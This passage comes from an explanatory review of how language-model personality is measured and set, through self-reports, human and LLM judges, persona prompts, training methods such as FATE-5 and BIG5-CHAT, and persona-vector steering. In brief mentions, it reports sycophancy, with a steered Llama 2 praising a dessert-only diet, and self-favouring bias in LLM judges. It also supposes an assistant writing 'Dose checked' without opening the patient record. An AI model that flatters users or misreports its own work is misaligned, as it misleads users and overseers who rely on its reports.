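People's ratings agreed moderately well with the judges' ratings, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' self-reports had almost no correlation with people's ratings, averaging 0.09. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as far more guarded. The figure for guardedness is relevant to the hospital's developers, and the figure for boldness, which includes originality, is relevant to the novelists' developers.

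Noise in the human ratings can't explain the gap. Random error limits the correlation between two measures to the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For guardedness, the reliability of the human ratings was 0.62 and that of the self-reports was close to 1, so the correlation could have been as high as about 0.78, but it was −0.14.

Verbosity is a partial exception. Models' descriptions of their own wordiness had a correlation of 0.40 with people's ratings, though they barely predicted how many words the models wrote (0.12). The 0.40 is also uncertain. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models, but the study had 25, some of them closely related models from the same company, and 20 requests is also a small sample. The models described themselves by picking numbers but were observed in open conversation, so the change of format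 may explain some of the gap between their self-descriptions and their behavior.

### Are these old traits under new names?

Dregger and colleagues object that a factor found in data from machines is not necessarily a new trait. An earlier list of chatbot traits had separate entries for "approachable", "social-inclined" and "social-assisting", and all three sound like agreeableness. Contreras's factors could also be familiar traits under new names. Boldness, for instance, might be mostly extraversion.

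Contreras did compare the five factors with the Big Five and found no correlation that was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But the largest correlation, between boldness and extraversion, was 0.53, and a test with only 25 models could easily miss a real overlap of that size. Some of the Big Five scores were also unreliable. Extraversion, for example, had an alpha of 0.17 until Contreras discarded the reverse-keyed items. A low correlation with a poor measure is weak evidence that two traits are different, so the comparison does not answer the objection.

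Psychology research, such as findings about conscientious employees, helps a developer only if the model's trait is the same as the human one. A developer who reports a "guardedness" score at least doesn't imply that the two are the same. Either way, there is still a gap between models' self-reports and their behaviour. Before this study, that gap could be blamed on human vocabulary that didn't suit models, but Contreras used vocabulary written for models and still found it.

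### Scenarios in place of statements

Another approach measures the same traits as human personality tests but uses different questions. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called TRAIT, in which a model is given a user's problem and chooses a reply.

The researchers began with 71 items from the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire about manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 more specific descriptions. For each description, the researchers drew 20 everyday situations at random from a large database, and GPT-4 picked the five most relevant and wrote a user's question around each. Each of the resulting 8,000 questions has four possible replies, two typical of someone high in the trait and two typical of someone low in it.

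The item "I'm outgoing and sociable", for instance, became a scenario in which a user walks to clear their mind but finds that inviting friends spoils the peace. If the model suggests walking alone or taking up a quiet hobby, the reply counts as low in extraversion; if it suggests keeping the walks sociable or inviting a friend to a mindfulness class, the reply counts as high. Two psychologists who saw 200 of the questions told the high replies from the low ones 97.5% of the time.

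Lee and colleagues compared TRAIT with older tests written for people, using eight models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B. When the models could answer freely, they refused 54% of the Big Five Inventory's questions but only 3% of TRAIT's Big Five questions. Instructions to be high or low in a trait moved the score in the right direction 77.5% of the time on TRAIT, compared with 45% on the inventory. Swapping the order of the options changed 33.5% of answers, down from 62%. But rewording a question still changed about a quarter of the answers, which is no better than on the older tests.

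TRAIT's scores also raise doubts about whether the models had traits in the ordinary sense. When five scenarios came from the same description, the models often chose the high-trait reply in two or three of them, and rarely in all or none. Lee and colleagues point out that people also behave differently in different situations. Still, a tendency that appears in half the relevant situations is a weak basis for a product. GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and GPT-3.5 all scored between 91 and 93 on conscientiousness, so that score won't help the hospital choose between two good models.

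Scenarios come closer to real use than statements about oneself, but the model still only chooses an answer from a list, such as recommending that a dose be double-checked, rather than doing the task. The two formats may not measure the same thing. Contreras also wrote 60 scenario questions about the same tendencies as the 240 statements, and the models' ranking on the scenarios was unrelated to their ranking on the statements (a correlation of −0.07).

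### Rewording the human items

A more modest fix is to rewrite the items so that they make sense for a model. Tosato and colleagues did this with the Big Five Inventory to produce the BFI-LLM. *Language Model Linguistic Personality Assessment* (LMLPA, 2024) adapts the same inventory but assesses the traits expressed in the model's language, because its developers doubted that self-report suits models.

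Zierahn and colleagues tested whether such rewording is enough. They first assessed whether the items of five Big Five inventories were suitable for language models. Adapted items could pass, but the human originals did not. A test labelled as being for machines may not suit them either. Dregger and colleagues report that the Machine Personality Inventory, which takes its items from a human item pool, scored 0.29 for suitability to chatbots, below the usual minimum of 0.80. A standard human inventory got the same score.

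Zierahn and colleagues then gave the best of the five inventories to 244 models from 49 families. The five human factors still did not appear. Four of the traits correlated with each other at 0.92 or more, so they were practically one trait. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Badly worded items were therefore not the main problem. The four traits may correlate because they all reflect how favourably a model describes itself, since tuned models again gave more socially desirable answers than base models.

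Tests can evidently find larger differences between models when they measure other qualities. On Contreras's responsiveness scale, average scores ranged from 1.49 for Gemma 3 27B to 3.79 for Claude Haiku 4.5. But these scores were still self-reports, and they did not match what people observed.

### What users perceive

A chatbot's users can rate its personality. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, created 500 chatbots from GPT-4o, each with its own personality design, and had people talk to them. The chatbots' answers to human personality scales correlated only weakly with the personality users perceived and with the quality of the interaction.

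Zou and colleagues set their chatbots' personalities deliberately, which is closer to a developer's situation than Contreras's comparison of different companies' unmodified models. The chatbots' self-reports were still a poor guide to how they came across. The task also affected the result, so a rating from small talk may not hold for a chatbot that gives advice.

If a shop wants customers to find its chatbot friendly, asking them is the right test. For other traits, users may not see enough to judge. People in the parcel experiment watched at most 128 seconds of video, then answered questions about conscientiousness, including whether the system sticks to a task until it is done. Their answers were highly consistent across items (alpha = 0.95). Viewers can hardly have observed much persistence in two minutes, so they were probably extending a general good or bad impression to every item.

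Ratings also depend on the rater. Dregger and colleagues found that people who readily attribute human qualities to machines gave somewhat higher scores for conscientiousness and humour in the film experiment, and for Machiavellianism in the phishing experiment.

Observers may rate models too generously, at least when they rely on the models' self-descriptions. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* describes a 2026 study in which ten people read self-descriptions by 70 human participants and by seven models, including ChatGPT-4o, Llama-3 and Gemini 2.5. The readers tended to rate the models higher than the humans on every trait, especially emotional stability.

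### Language models as judges

Human raters are slow and expensive, so many researchers use LLM judges. Contreras's fairly careful procedure used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each judge received instructions with four worked examples, read the reply, and rated how well five statements, one per trait, described it. Each statement appeared at random in an ordinary or a reverse-keyed version. No judge rated a model from its own company, because judges tend to favour their own output. The final score was the median of the three judges' ratings, or the average where only two judges were eligible.

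The first check is whether the judges agree with one another. They did on guardedness, but their average correlations on responsiveness, boldness and deference were 0.53, 0.48 and 0.32, below the minimum of 0.65 that Contreras had set in advance. Human raters also disagreed about individual replies, particularly on responsiveness and deference. Their scores were usable only because Contreras averaged many ratings for each model (a median of 37).

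Model judges can agree with one another and still be wrong, because they can share a bias. Their verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the number of words, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. People apparently meant something else by a wordy reply, such as padding, and adding more model judges would not have revealed the difference. Shared bias can also affect ratings of people's writing. In the Mainz study, chatbots rated the human authors as more open and higher in self-esteem than the human raters did.

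Responsiveness shows how this could mislead a developer. Models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings, while the judges' and people's ratings correlated at 0.59. If all three sets of scores reflected a single real quality, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should be at least the product of the other two, about 0.3. The lower observed figure suggests that the judges and the self-reports share something that people's ratings do not reflect, though with 25 models the shortfall could be chance. A developer who checked self-reports only against LLM judges would still have concluded that they were fairly accurate, so it is worth having people rate a sample of the same replies.

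### What a judge of text cannot see

A human or machine judge can rate only what it is shown. Suppose the hospital's assistant approves an order with the note "Dose checked against weight and kidney function." The note sounds careful whether or not the assistant opened the patient's record, so the judge also needs a log of what the assistant looked up.

Missed errors are even harder to detect, because a note approving a wrong order can be identical to one approving a correct order. To tell them apart, the judge needs the order, the record and the correct answer, and it is then grading the assistant's work rather than rating its personality.

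The developers of the novelists' assistant can overlook a different problem. A judge who reads one reply at a time may call a plot twist highly original without knowing that the assistant has offered the same twist to the last fifty writers. Someone has to compare the replies to notice the repetition.

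## Setting a trait with prompts and with training

The easiest way to set a trait is with a persona prompt, which tells the model what character or traits to display. Anyone who can write a system prompt can write one. Training takes more work because it changes the model itself or adds a trained part to it. Whether it is worth the extra work depends on how well a prompt alone sets the trait.

### Adjectives at nine strengths

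Serapio-García and colleagues built their prompts from 104 adjectives. They started with pairs of opposites, such as "silent" and "talkative", that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had identified as markers of the Big Five traits in people's ratings. A psychometrician then added pairs for facets that Goldberg's list missed.

The prompts set the strength of a trait on a nine-level scale, mostly by changing the adverb before each adjective. Levels 1 to 4 use adjectives for the low end of the trait, with "extremely" at level 1, "very" at level 2, no adverb at level 3 and "a bit" at level 4. Level 5 uses "neither" one "nor" the other, and levels 6 to 9 use the high-end adjectives, from "a bit" up to "extremely". The level 7 description for extraversion is "I'm extraverted, energetic, talkative, bold, active, assertive, and adventurous." At level 4, the same character is a bit introverted, a bit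 unenergetic and so on. The researchers put each description in the prompt next to one of the 50 biographies from their earlier tests.

The lists of adjectives include traits that a developer may not want. Those for high conscientiousness include "thrifty" as well as "responsible", and those for high openness include "intelligent" and "socially progressive". A developer who used the high-openness prompt to make an assistant for novelists more curious would therefore also be prompting it to be socially progressive. The prompt for the lowest level of openness describes the model as extremely unintelligent. Some of the social media posts that Flan-PaLM 540B wrote at that level expressed conservative political views.

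The 2,250 prompts combined five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies, and each model completed the 300-item IPIP-NEO under every prompt. In eleven of the twelve models, the average rank correlation between the requested level and the resulting score was at least 0.80. The table shows this correlation for two traits, along with the median score (on a scale of 1 to 5) at the lowest and highest levels.

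| Model | Conscientiousness: correlation | Conscientiousness: level 1 to level 9 | Openness: correlation | Openness: level 1 to level 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.86 | 2.57 to 3.42 | 0.80 | 2.62 to 3.25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.86 | 1.73 to 4.33 | 0.90 | 1.63 to 3.72 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.98 | 1.37 to 4.33 | 0.97 | 1.10 to 3.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 1.23 to 4.85 | 0.97 | 1.12 to 4.42 |
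| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.97 | 1.12 to 5.00 | 0.96 | 1.30 to 4.78 |

A developer who looks only at the rank correlation could wrongly conclude that a prompt worked, because the correlation shows only whether scores rise in the right order. GPT-4o mini's openness scores had a correlation of 0.97, but when the prompt called it extremely imaginative, creative and curious, its median score was 3.38, not far above the middle of the scale.

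### What happens to the other traits

Prompts meant to change one trait also moved the others, though by less. In Flan-PaLMChilla, a 62B model, openness stayed near 3.00 while the researchers shaped the other four traits. Conscientiousness and neuroticism drifted the most when a prompt targeted a different trait. That is a drawback for the hospital, which wants its assistant to stay just as careful if someone later makes its tone friendlier.

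Control weakened when the researchers set all five traits at once, each to "extremely low" or "extremely high", in all 32 combinations. GPT-4o's scores moved by an average of 2.52 points between the two extremes, compared with 3.54 when the prompt set one trait at a time. Its median conscientiousness score at "extremely high" fell from 4.85 to 3.95. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average movement fell from 2.46 points to 0.98. The longer prompt may partly explain the drop, but some combinations of traits may also be hard to portray together, such as being extremely organised and extremely impulsive. A developer who specifies several traits for a product should expect each to come out weaker than it would alone.

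### From questionnaires to posts

Four of the models were also prompted with the same 2,250 descriptions to write social media posts, and a separate program, trained on real people's posts, estimated the writer's personality. The correlation between the requested and estimated trait levels averaged 0.68 for Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.82 for GPT-4o. Flan-PaLM's correlation was lowest for openness, at 0.47.

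The models' questionnaire scores also correlated with the personality estimated from their posts, at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 for people. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the model was given the same list of adjectives for both tasks and told that the posts must reflect the person's character. People writing about their weekend have no such instructions. The result shows that the adjectives affect free writing as well as questionnaire answers, but not whether they affect a model's choices.

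### Prompts with numbers

In *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, Cho and Cheong (2025) tested prompts that set traits with numbers, a method they call Big5-Scaler. The simplest version describes people high in a trait in one sentence and then gives the model its score, for example "Your conscientiousness score is 80 out of 100." A longer version gives a separate number for each of the 30 facets, and a third combines the two.

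They tried the prompts on Llama 3 8B, Phi-4 14B and a Mistral model, raising one trait in steps of ten while holding the others at 50. Most correlations between the number in the prompt and the questionnaire score exceeded 0.85. The correlations far below that all came from Llama, with −0.24 for openness using the simple prompt on one inventory and 0.03 for conscientiousness using the facet prompt.

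Then they gave 50 simulated characters random scores on all five traits and measured how far the questionnaire results fell from the targets. They used the root mean squared error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √(average of (measured score − target score)²)

The average error ranged from 20.9 points out of 100 for the best combination of model, prompt and scale to 33.0 for the worst. If targets are spread evenly from 0 to 100, always guessing 50 gives an error of 100/√12, or about 28.9. Many combinations therefore did little or no better than a fixed guess.

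Both results can be true at once. Suppose the hospital's developers set conscientiousness to five levels and measure the following.

| Target | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 |
| Error | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 | −20 |

The points lie on a rising straight line, so the correlation is 1. But the squared errors average 1,200, so the RMSE is 34.6, only slightly better than the 35.4 from guessing 50 for all five targets. The model's score rises whenever the target does, but it starts far too high and rises by only 5 for each 25-point increase in the target, and correlation doesn't measure either fault.

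Phi-4 came close to this with the simple prompt on a scale of 100. Its correlations on the 120-item version of the IPIP-NEO were between 0.94 and 0.99, and its RMSE was 28.6. (Some of that gap has another cause, because the correlations come from moving one trait at a time and the errors from setting all five.)

More detail in the prompt did not reliably help. Phi-4 and Mistral usually followed the short prompt more accurately than the one with 30 numbers, while Llama did somewhat better with the long one. The differences between characters were also hard to see in conversation. Three LLM judges read dialogues between two of these characters and said which was higher in a trait, or that they were about equal. The judges scored between 35% and 47%, compared with 33% for guessing.

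### Middle levels, roles and tone

Older models had particular trouble with moderate trait levels. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B write short texts at trait levels from 1 to 5. When a text missed a middle level, it almost always came out as clearly high or clearly low, usually in the direction the model already leaned. GPT-3.5 Turbo leaned strongly towards high conscientiousness and agreeableness. Most of the models also came across as low in neuroticism even when the prompt asked for a high level, though GPT-4o leaned that way only slightly. The classifier that graded the texts was also least accurate on neuroticism, so some of these apparent misses may be grading errors. The researchers concluded that it makes more sense to ask for "high"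 or "low" than for anything finer.

By contrast, GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, could be prompted to show high neuroticism. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) prompted it to be high in one trait or specified no trait. They combined this with a role (chat partner, electronics salesperson or customer) and a style (emotional, rational or unspecified). They generated 20 English dialogues for each of the 54 combinations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the personality expressed in them. When GPT-5.2 was a chat partner prompted to be high in neuroticism, it received the maximum neuroticism score in every style.

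The other traits depended much more on the rest of the prompt. The table shows roughly what share of the variation in each rating came from the trait instruction, the role and the style. The remainder came from interactions among these three and from chance.

| Trait | Trait instruction | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% |
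| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% |

Telling GPT-5.2 to be rational or emotional affected its conscientiousness about six times as much as telling it to be conscientious. The job it was given affected its openness nearly as much as the trait instruction did, and more than the trait instruction when the researchers didn't specify a style. In the salesperson role, every trait instruction except the one for neuroticism produced much the same overall profile. A developer who tests an "open" persona in casual chat and then deploys it to sell televisions may find that it loses most of its openness.

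The 7% should be interpreted cautiously for two reasons. The researchers asked only for high levels, so if GPT-5.2 already came across as fairly conscientious, the instruction could not have raised its rating much. The ratings are also a judge's impressions. A second judge, o3-mini, gave broadly similar ratings, but both may have scored a cool, logical tone as conscientiousness.

### Training on dialogues

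A persona prompt relies on what the model already associates with a word like "conscientious", while training can supply examples of the trait. In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted examples based on how real people write. They found no large collection of conversations labelled with the speakers' personalities, so they made one with 100,000 short dialogues.

They began with 846,304 Facebook posts whose authors had Big Five scores, and used them to fine-tune five copies of Llama 3 8B, one per trait, to write like someone high or low in it. These were the "experts". Then they took 10,000 everyday scenes from an existing collection of dialogues that GPT-3.5 had written. For each scene they kept the first speaker's line and generated ten new replies, one for the high and one for the low end of each trait. At each word, they added the expert's scores for the possible next words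 to an ordinary model's scores:

combined score = ordinary model's score + γ × expert's score

A larger γ increases the expert's influence. In one pair of replies, the high-openness speaker wants to grab some snacks and make it more fun, while the low-openness speaker would prefer to stick to the plan.

Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and 70B on the dialogues in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the reply with the desired trait. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses two replies to the same line, one high in the trait and one low, and trains the model to make the desired one more likely relative to the other. The table compares both methods with a prompt that describes the trait. Scores are averaged over the Big Five on the 120-item IPIP-NEO, and a good method scores close to 5 when the target is high and close to 1 when it is low.

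| Method | 8B: target high | 8B: target low | 70B: target high | 70B: target low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 4.5 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.4 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| DPO | 4.7 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 1.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training works better than prompting, but in these results the advantage is small and inconsistent. Prompting alone had already moved the 70B model's scores almost to the ends of the scale. With the 8B model, DPO pushed high scores higher but did worse at the low end, and it hardly affected neuroticism, which scored 3.8 when the target was high and 3.7 when it was low. They also report that trait correlations in the trained models, especially the fine-tuned ones, were closer to those in people, which may matter more to someone simulating people than to someone building a product.

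Li and colleagues also prompted the trained models, naming the trait and its level in the instructions at test time as they had in training. The experiment therefore can't show whether a trained trait would appear without being named in the prompt, and not having to name it is one of the main reasons a developer might pay for training.

The content of the examples also matters. Facebook posts by conscientious people can teach a model how such people talk, but not how they check a prescription. For the hospital, examples of orders checked properly and improperly would probably be better material, even though they are not usually considered personality data.

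### How FATE-5 works

*FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, October 2026) presents a two-stage method intended to reduce the error that remained with Big5-Scaler. The method is meant to produce any combination of five trait scores, each between 0 and 100, while keeping the conversation natural.

The first stage trains an encoder, a small network that turns the five target scores into a "soft prompt". A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers. The encoder produces 64 such lists, which need not correspond to actual words, and places them before the conversation. This stage doesn't change the language model itself.

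It learns from two measures of error, or losses. The dialogue loss is small when the model, given a profile and a conversation, assigns high probability to a reply that a person with that profile might give:

dialogue loss = −(sum of log probabilities of the words in the reply)

The examples were about 30,000 dialogues from BIG5-CHAT and 16,000 exchanges from Reddit, where the authors' own trait scores were known.

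The survey loss trains the model to answer questionnaires in line with its target. Nobody with exactly the right profile is available to supply the answers, so the researchers worked backwards from the scoring rules. They rescaled each target to a number p between 0 and 1 and, on a five-point scale, used:

ordinary item: answer = 1 + 4p, rounded

reverse-keyed item: answer = 5 − 4p, rounded

If target conscientiousness is 80, p is 0.8, so the right answer to "I like order" is 4.2, which rounds to 4. The right answer to "I make a mess of things" is 1.8, which rounds to 2. After a short warm-up on dialogue alone, the encoder trained on a weighted sum of the dialogue loss (0.6) and the survey loss (0.4).

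Replies written with a soft prompt tend to be somewhat stilted. The second stage tries to fix that. For each of 200 random profiles, the model writes five candidate replies, and a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, rates how natural each one is and guesses the profile behind it. Each candidate then gets a reward:

reward = naturalness − λ × profile error

The profile error is the RMSE between the guessed profile and the target, and λ sets how much this error lowers the reward. Suppose one reply has a naturalness of 75 and a profile error of 30, while another has a naturalness of 50 and an error of 10. With λ = 1, the more natural reply gets the higher reward, 45 compared with 40. With λ = 2, the reply closer to the target profile gets the higher reward, 30 compared with 15.

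The replies with the highest and lowest rewards form a pair for DPO, which trains a small set of extra weights attached to the model:

loss = −log σ(β × (rise of the better reply − rise of the worse reply))

The "rise" is how much the log probability of a reply has increased since the stage began. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.1, controls how strongly the difference between the two replies' rises affects training. The loss falls as the better reply's rise increases relative to the worse reply's.

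### Five methods compared

Cho and colleagues compared FATE-5 with four other methods on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 13B, which are small and old models by the standards of December 2026. The other methods were Big5-Scaler prompts; steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a direction associated with a trait; and PsychAdapter and DPG, which each use a trained network to adjust the model to suit the profile. The researchers rebuilt the other methods themselves, except for the prompts, so the originals might do better.

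Two characters with random profiles talked for ten turns, and three LLM judges picked the one higher in a given trait and rated how natural the dialogue was. Separately, the models filled in two questionnaires. Each cell gives the results for Llama, Gemma and OLMo in that order.

| Method | Trait accuracy (%) | Naturalness (0–100) | Correlation of target and recovered score | Recovery error (RMSE) |
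|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big5-Scaler prompt | 64, 65, 51 | 39, 54, 40 | 0.93, 0.86, 0.65 | 20.7, 18.0, 25.4 |
| Steering vectors | 77, 74, 80 | 3, 8, 22 | 0.45, 0.74, 0.78 | 28.8, 28.6, 26.8 |
| PsychAdapter | 77, 79, 70 | 15, 28, 21 | 0.67, 0.36, 0.66 | 28.8, 39.8, 27.3 |
| DPG | 67, 63, 70 | 34, 35, 27 | 0.74, 0.48, 0.69 | 28.5, 30.8, 28.7 |
| FATE-5 | 75, 76, 73 | 43, 39, 45 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 | 10.5, 8.9, 12.4 |

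The correlations in the table come from questions in a conversational style. When the models had to reply with a single digit, FATE-5's correlations were 0.97 to 0.99, and those of the other methods ranged from −0.10 to 0.94.

FATE-5 does much better than the other four methods on questionnaires. It shifts traits in the right direction and gets close to the target, while three of the others have errors close to or worse than the 28.9 of a fixed guess. But FATE-5 was the only method that trained on questionnaires. The two used for testing were different from the two used for training, and the model had never seen the conversational format, so it wasn't reciting memorised answers. Still, Big Five inventories resemble each other, so training on one probably helps with another. One of the test inventories, the BFI-2, is an extension of one of the training inventories.

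The dialogues are a better guide to what a user would notice, and the lead mostly disappears there. The judges picked the right character about three times in four, compared with half by chance, so an RMSE of 10 on a questionnaire evidently does not make a trait obvious to someone reading the conversation. Some of the mistakes are understandable, because if the targets were spread evenly, nearly a fifth of the pairs would have been less than ten points apart. But steering did about as well on this measure, and with 100 dialogues per method on each model, differences of a few points mean little.

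FATE-5's main advantage in dialogue is that it makes traits visible while keeping the conversation fairly natural, which steering did not do in this test. Ratings of 50 Llama dialogues by 59 people support this. FATE-5 scored 79% for trait accuracy and 68 for naturalness, while steering scored 79% and 20. Plain prompting scored 73% and 74, so it was slightly less accurate than FATE-5 but more natural, and it needs no training. With ten dialogues per method, the difference in accuracy might not be real.

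Cho and colleagues also removed parts of FATE-5 one at a time on Llama. Without the survey loss, trait accuracy in dialogue fell from 75% to 51%, which is no better than chance. This is the best evidence that the questionnaire training changes how the model behaves in conversation as well as how it answers questionnaires. Without the preference stage, naturalness fell from 43 to 37.5, and accuracy from 75% to 71%.

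At λ = 2, accuracy rose to 79% and naturalness fell to 32.5, as expected. At λ = 0, where only naturalness was rewarded, naturalness unexpectedly fell further, to 19. The judge had rated naturalness in just five steps, so without the profile error to break ties, most groups of candidates tied and only 37 of the 200 profiles produced a usable pair. Developers who copy the method should check how many usable pairs remain before attributing bad prose to the trait.

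FATE-5 also requires access to the model's internals to insert the soft prompt and attach the extra weights. A hospital that buys access to a closed model over the internet therefore can't use FATE-5.

### The character a model comes with

That hospital starts with a model whose character its supplier has already trained. Anthropic described its method, "character training", in the 2024 post *Claude's Character*. Researchers write a list of traits, such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Claude generates messages relevant to a trait, writes several replies that fit the traits, and ranks them by how well they fit. Anthropic then trains a preference model on the rankings and uses it to train Claude. The method resembles the second stage of FATE-5, with the model judging its own replies and a written description in place of five numbers. People do not label the replies, but researchers check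 how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 covers much more than personality. It sets out values and priorities and the reasons for them, and relies more on judgment than on fixed rules. Claude uses it to produce training data, including example conversations and rankings of replies. OpenAI's Model Spec has moved in a similar direction. Since October 2026 it has been based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI is also exploring ways to teach its models why the principles matter.

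Neither document has an entry for conscientiousness as psychologists define it, though honesty and care overlap with parts of it. Both describe what the developers want their models to be like. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that training is imperfect and that Claude may not fit the description in every respect, and OpenAI has given its own reasons why its models fall short.

Outside evidence on how firmly a default character holds is patchy. The texts that Molchanova and colleagues collected suggest that defaults can be hard to override, since GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed agreeable even when told not to be. The GPT-5.2 dialogues suggest that defaults can also change with context. With no trait in the prompt, the model came across as more conscientious and less open in the shop than in casual chat. OpenAI may want this, since it intends tone and style to adapt to the setting. But Nagao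 and colleagues measured impressions, so it remains unknown whether the model's underlying habits, such as looking something up before answering, shift along with its tone.

The model's default behavior also makes it harder to tell what a persona prompt changes. If the hospital's assistant catches 19 of 20 planted errors with a prompt telling it to be conscientious, its developers still need to run the same orders without the prompt, because it might catch 19 anyway.

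## Setting a trait by steering the model's internal activity

Steering changes the model's internal activity without changing the prompt or the weights. A single number controls the strength of the steering.

### How a persona vector works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the list of numbers, called activations, that represents each word. You can think of each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some traits correspond roughly to a direction in that space, called a persona vector. Developers find and use a persona vector in five steps.

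1. They write instructions that ask the model to show the trait, and opposite instructions that ask it not to.
2. They have the model answer the same questions under both.
3. At one layer, they average the activations over each answer, and then over each set of answers.
4. They subtract the average for the answers without the trait from the average for the answers with it.
5. They take the instructions away and add a multiple of the difference at that layer while the model writes.

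In symbols:

v = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity without it)

steered activity = h + αv

Here h is the model's ordinary activity and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the trait.

Suppose a model's activity at each layer were just two numbers, and the novelists' developers wanted a vector for openness. Two answers written under the "be open" instruction have activity (4, 1) and (6, 3), which averages (5, 2). Two answers under the opposite instruction have (1, 2) and (3, 0), which averages (2, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the vector, (3, 1). Both sets answer the same questions, so the subtraction mostly cancels out whatever reflects the topic. If the activity on a new question is (2, 2), adding the vector at a strength of 0.5 moves it to (3.5, 2.5), and a strength of −0.5 moves it to (0.5, 1.5).

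The same vector can also measure a trait without changing the model's activity. The score is the sum of each activation multiplied by the matching number in the vector. The average open answer scores 5×3 + 2×1 = 17, and the average closed one scores 7. A new reply with activity (4, 3) scores 15, so it looks fairly open.

Researchers steered models this way before the term "persona vectors" existed. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues subtracted a model's activity on the word "Hate" from its activity on "Love". When they added the result to the model's activity, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged such differences over hundreds of pairs of examples to reduce noise. Adding their sycophancy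 vector made Llama 2 7B Chat praise a plan to eat only dessert, and subtracting it made the model object. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, with a procedure that starts from a plain-language description of the trait.

### Choosing the layer and the strength

When a vector comes from contrasting examples, developers can find the best place to add it only by trial and error, as *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) points out. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of Llama 2 Chat and got the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7B version and layer 14 or 15 in the 13B version.

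In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched more systematically. They steered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B towards eight thinking styles taken from Carl Jung. Psychologists have not validated Jung's scheme well, so they used it only as a list of behaviours. At each layer they raised the steering strength step by step until fewer than 80% of runs produced a readable questionnaire. They then tried finer steps at the layer where steering had moved the score most. In Llama, the best layer ranged from 5 to 18 depending on the style.

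Beyond a certain strength, steering harder usually makes a trait less visible. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. As strength increased, the behaviour typically became more visible and then faded, while the coherence and relevance of the replies fell throughout. The distance between the two sets of examples used to build each vector did not predict how well it would work (the correlation was −0.05). Collecting more examples let them steer harder before the text became incoherent.

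The chosen setting also depends on the measure used to compare settings. Zai and colleagues looked for the setting that changed questionnaire scores the most. The hospital's developers should look for the setting at which the model catches the most planted dosing errors, which could be steering at another layer or no steering.

### Which traits steering can move

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) is the broadest survey so far. The researchers made persona vectors for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, both small and well behind the leading models of December 2026. The traits came from four fields: talking to patients as a clinician, general style and personality, teaching young children, and working as an agent on tasks. gpt-oss-20b was also the judge, scoring how strongly each answer showed the trait from 0 to 100.

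Each trait then got a label based on its score without steering and its average gain at the highest strength, 2.5.

- Natural: it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points.
- Steerable: it scored below 70 and gained at least 10, with a rising trend in at least one layer.
- Intractable: it scored below 70 and gained no more than 10, or the method produced no usable examples.

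| Field | Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | Qwen3-8B: mean gain | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.4 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.6 |
| General | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.3 |
| Teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.1 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.7 |
| Agentic | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.4 |

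(The general traits for gpt-oss-20b add up to 18 because the model would not write the examples for one of them.)

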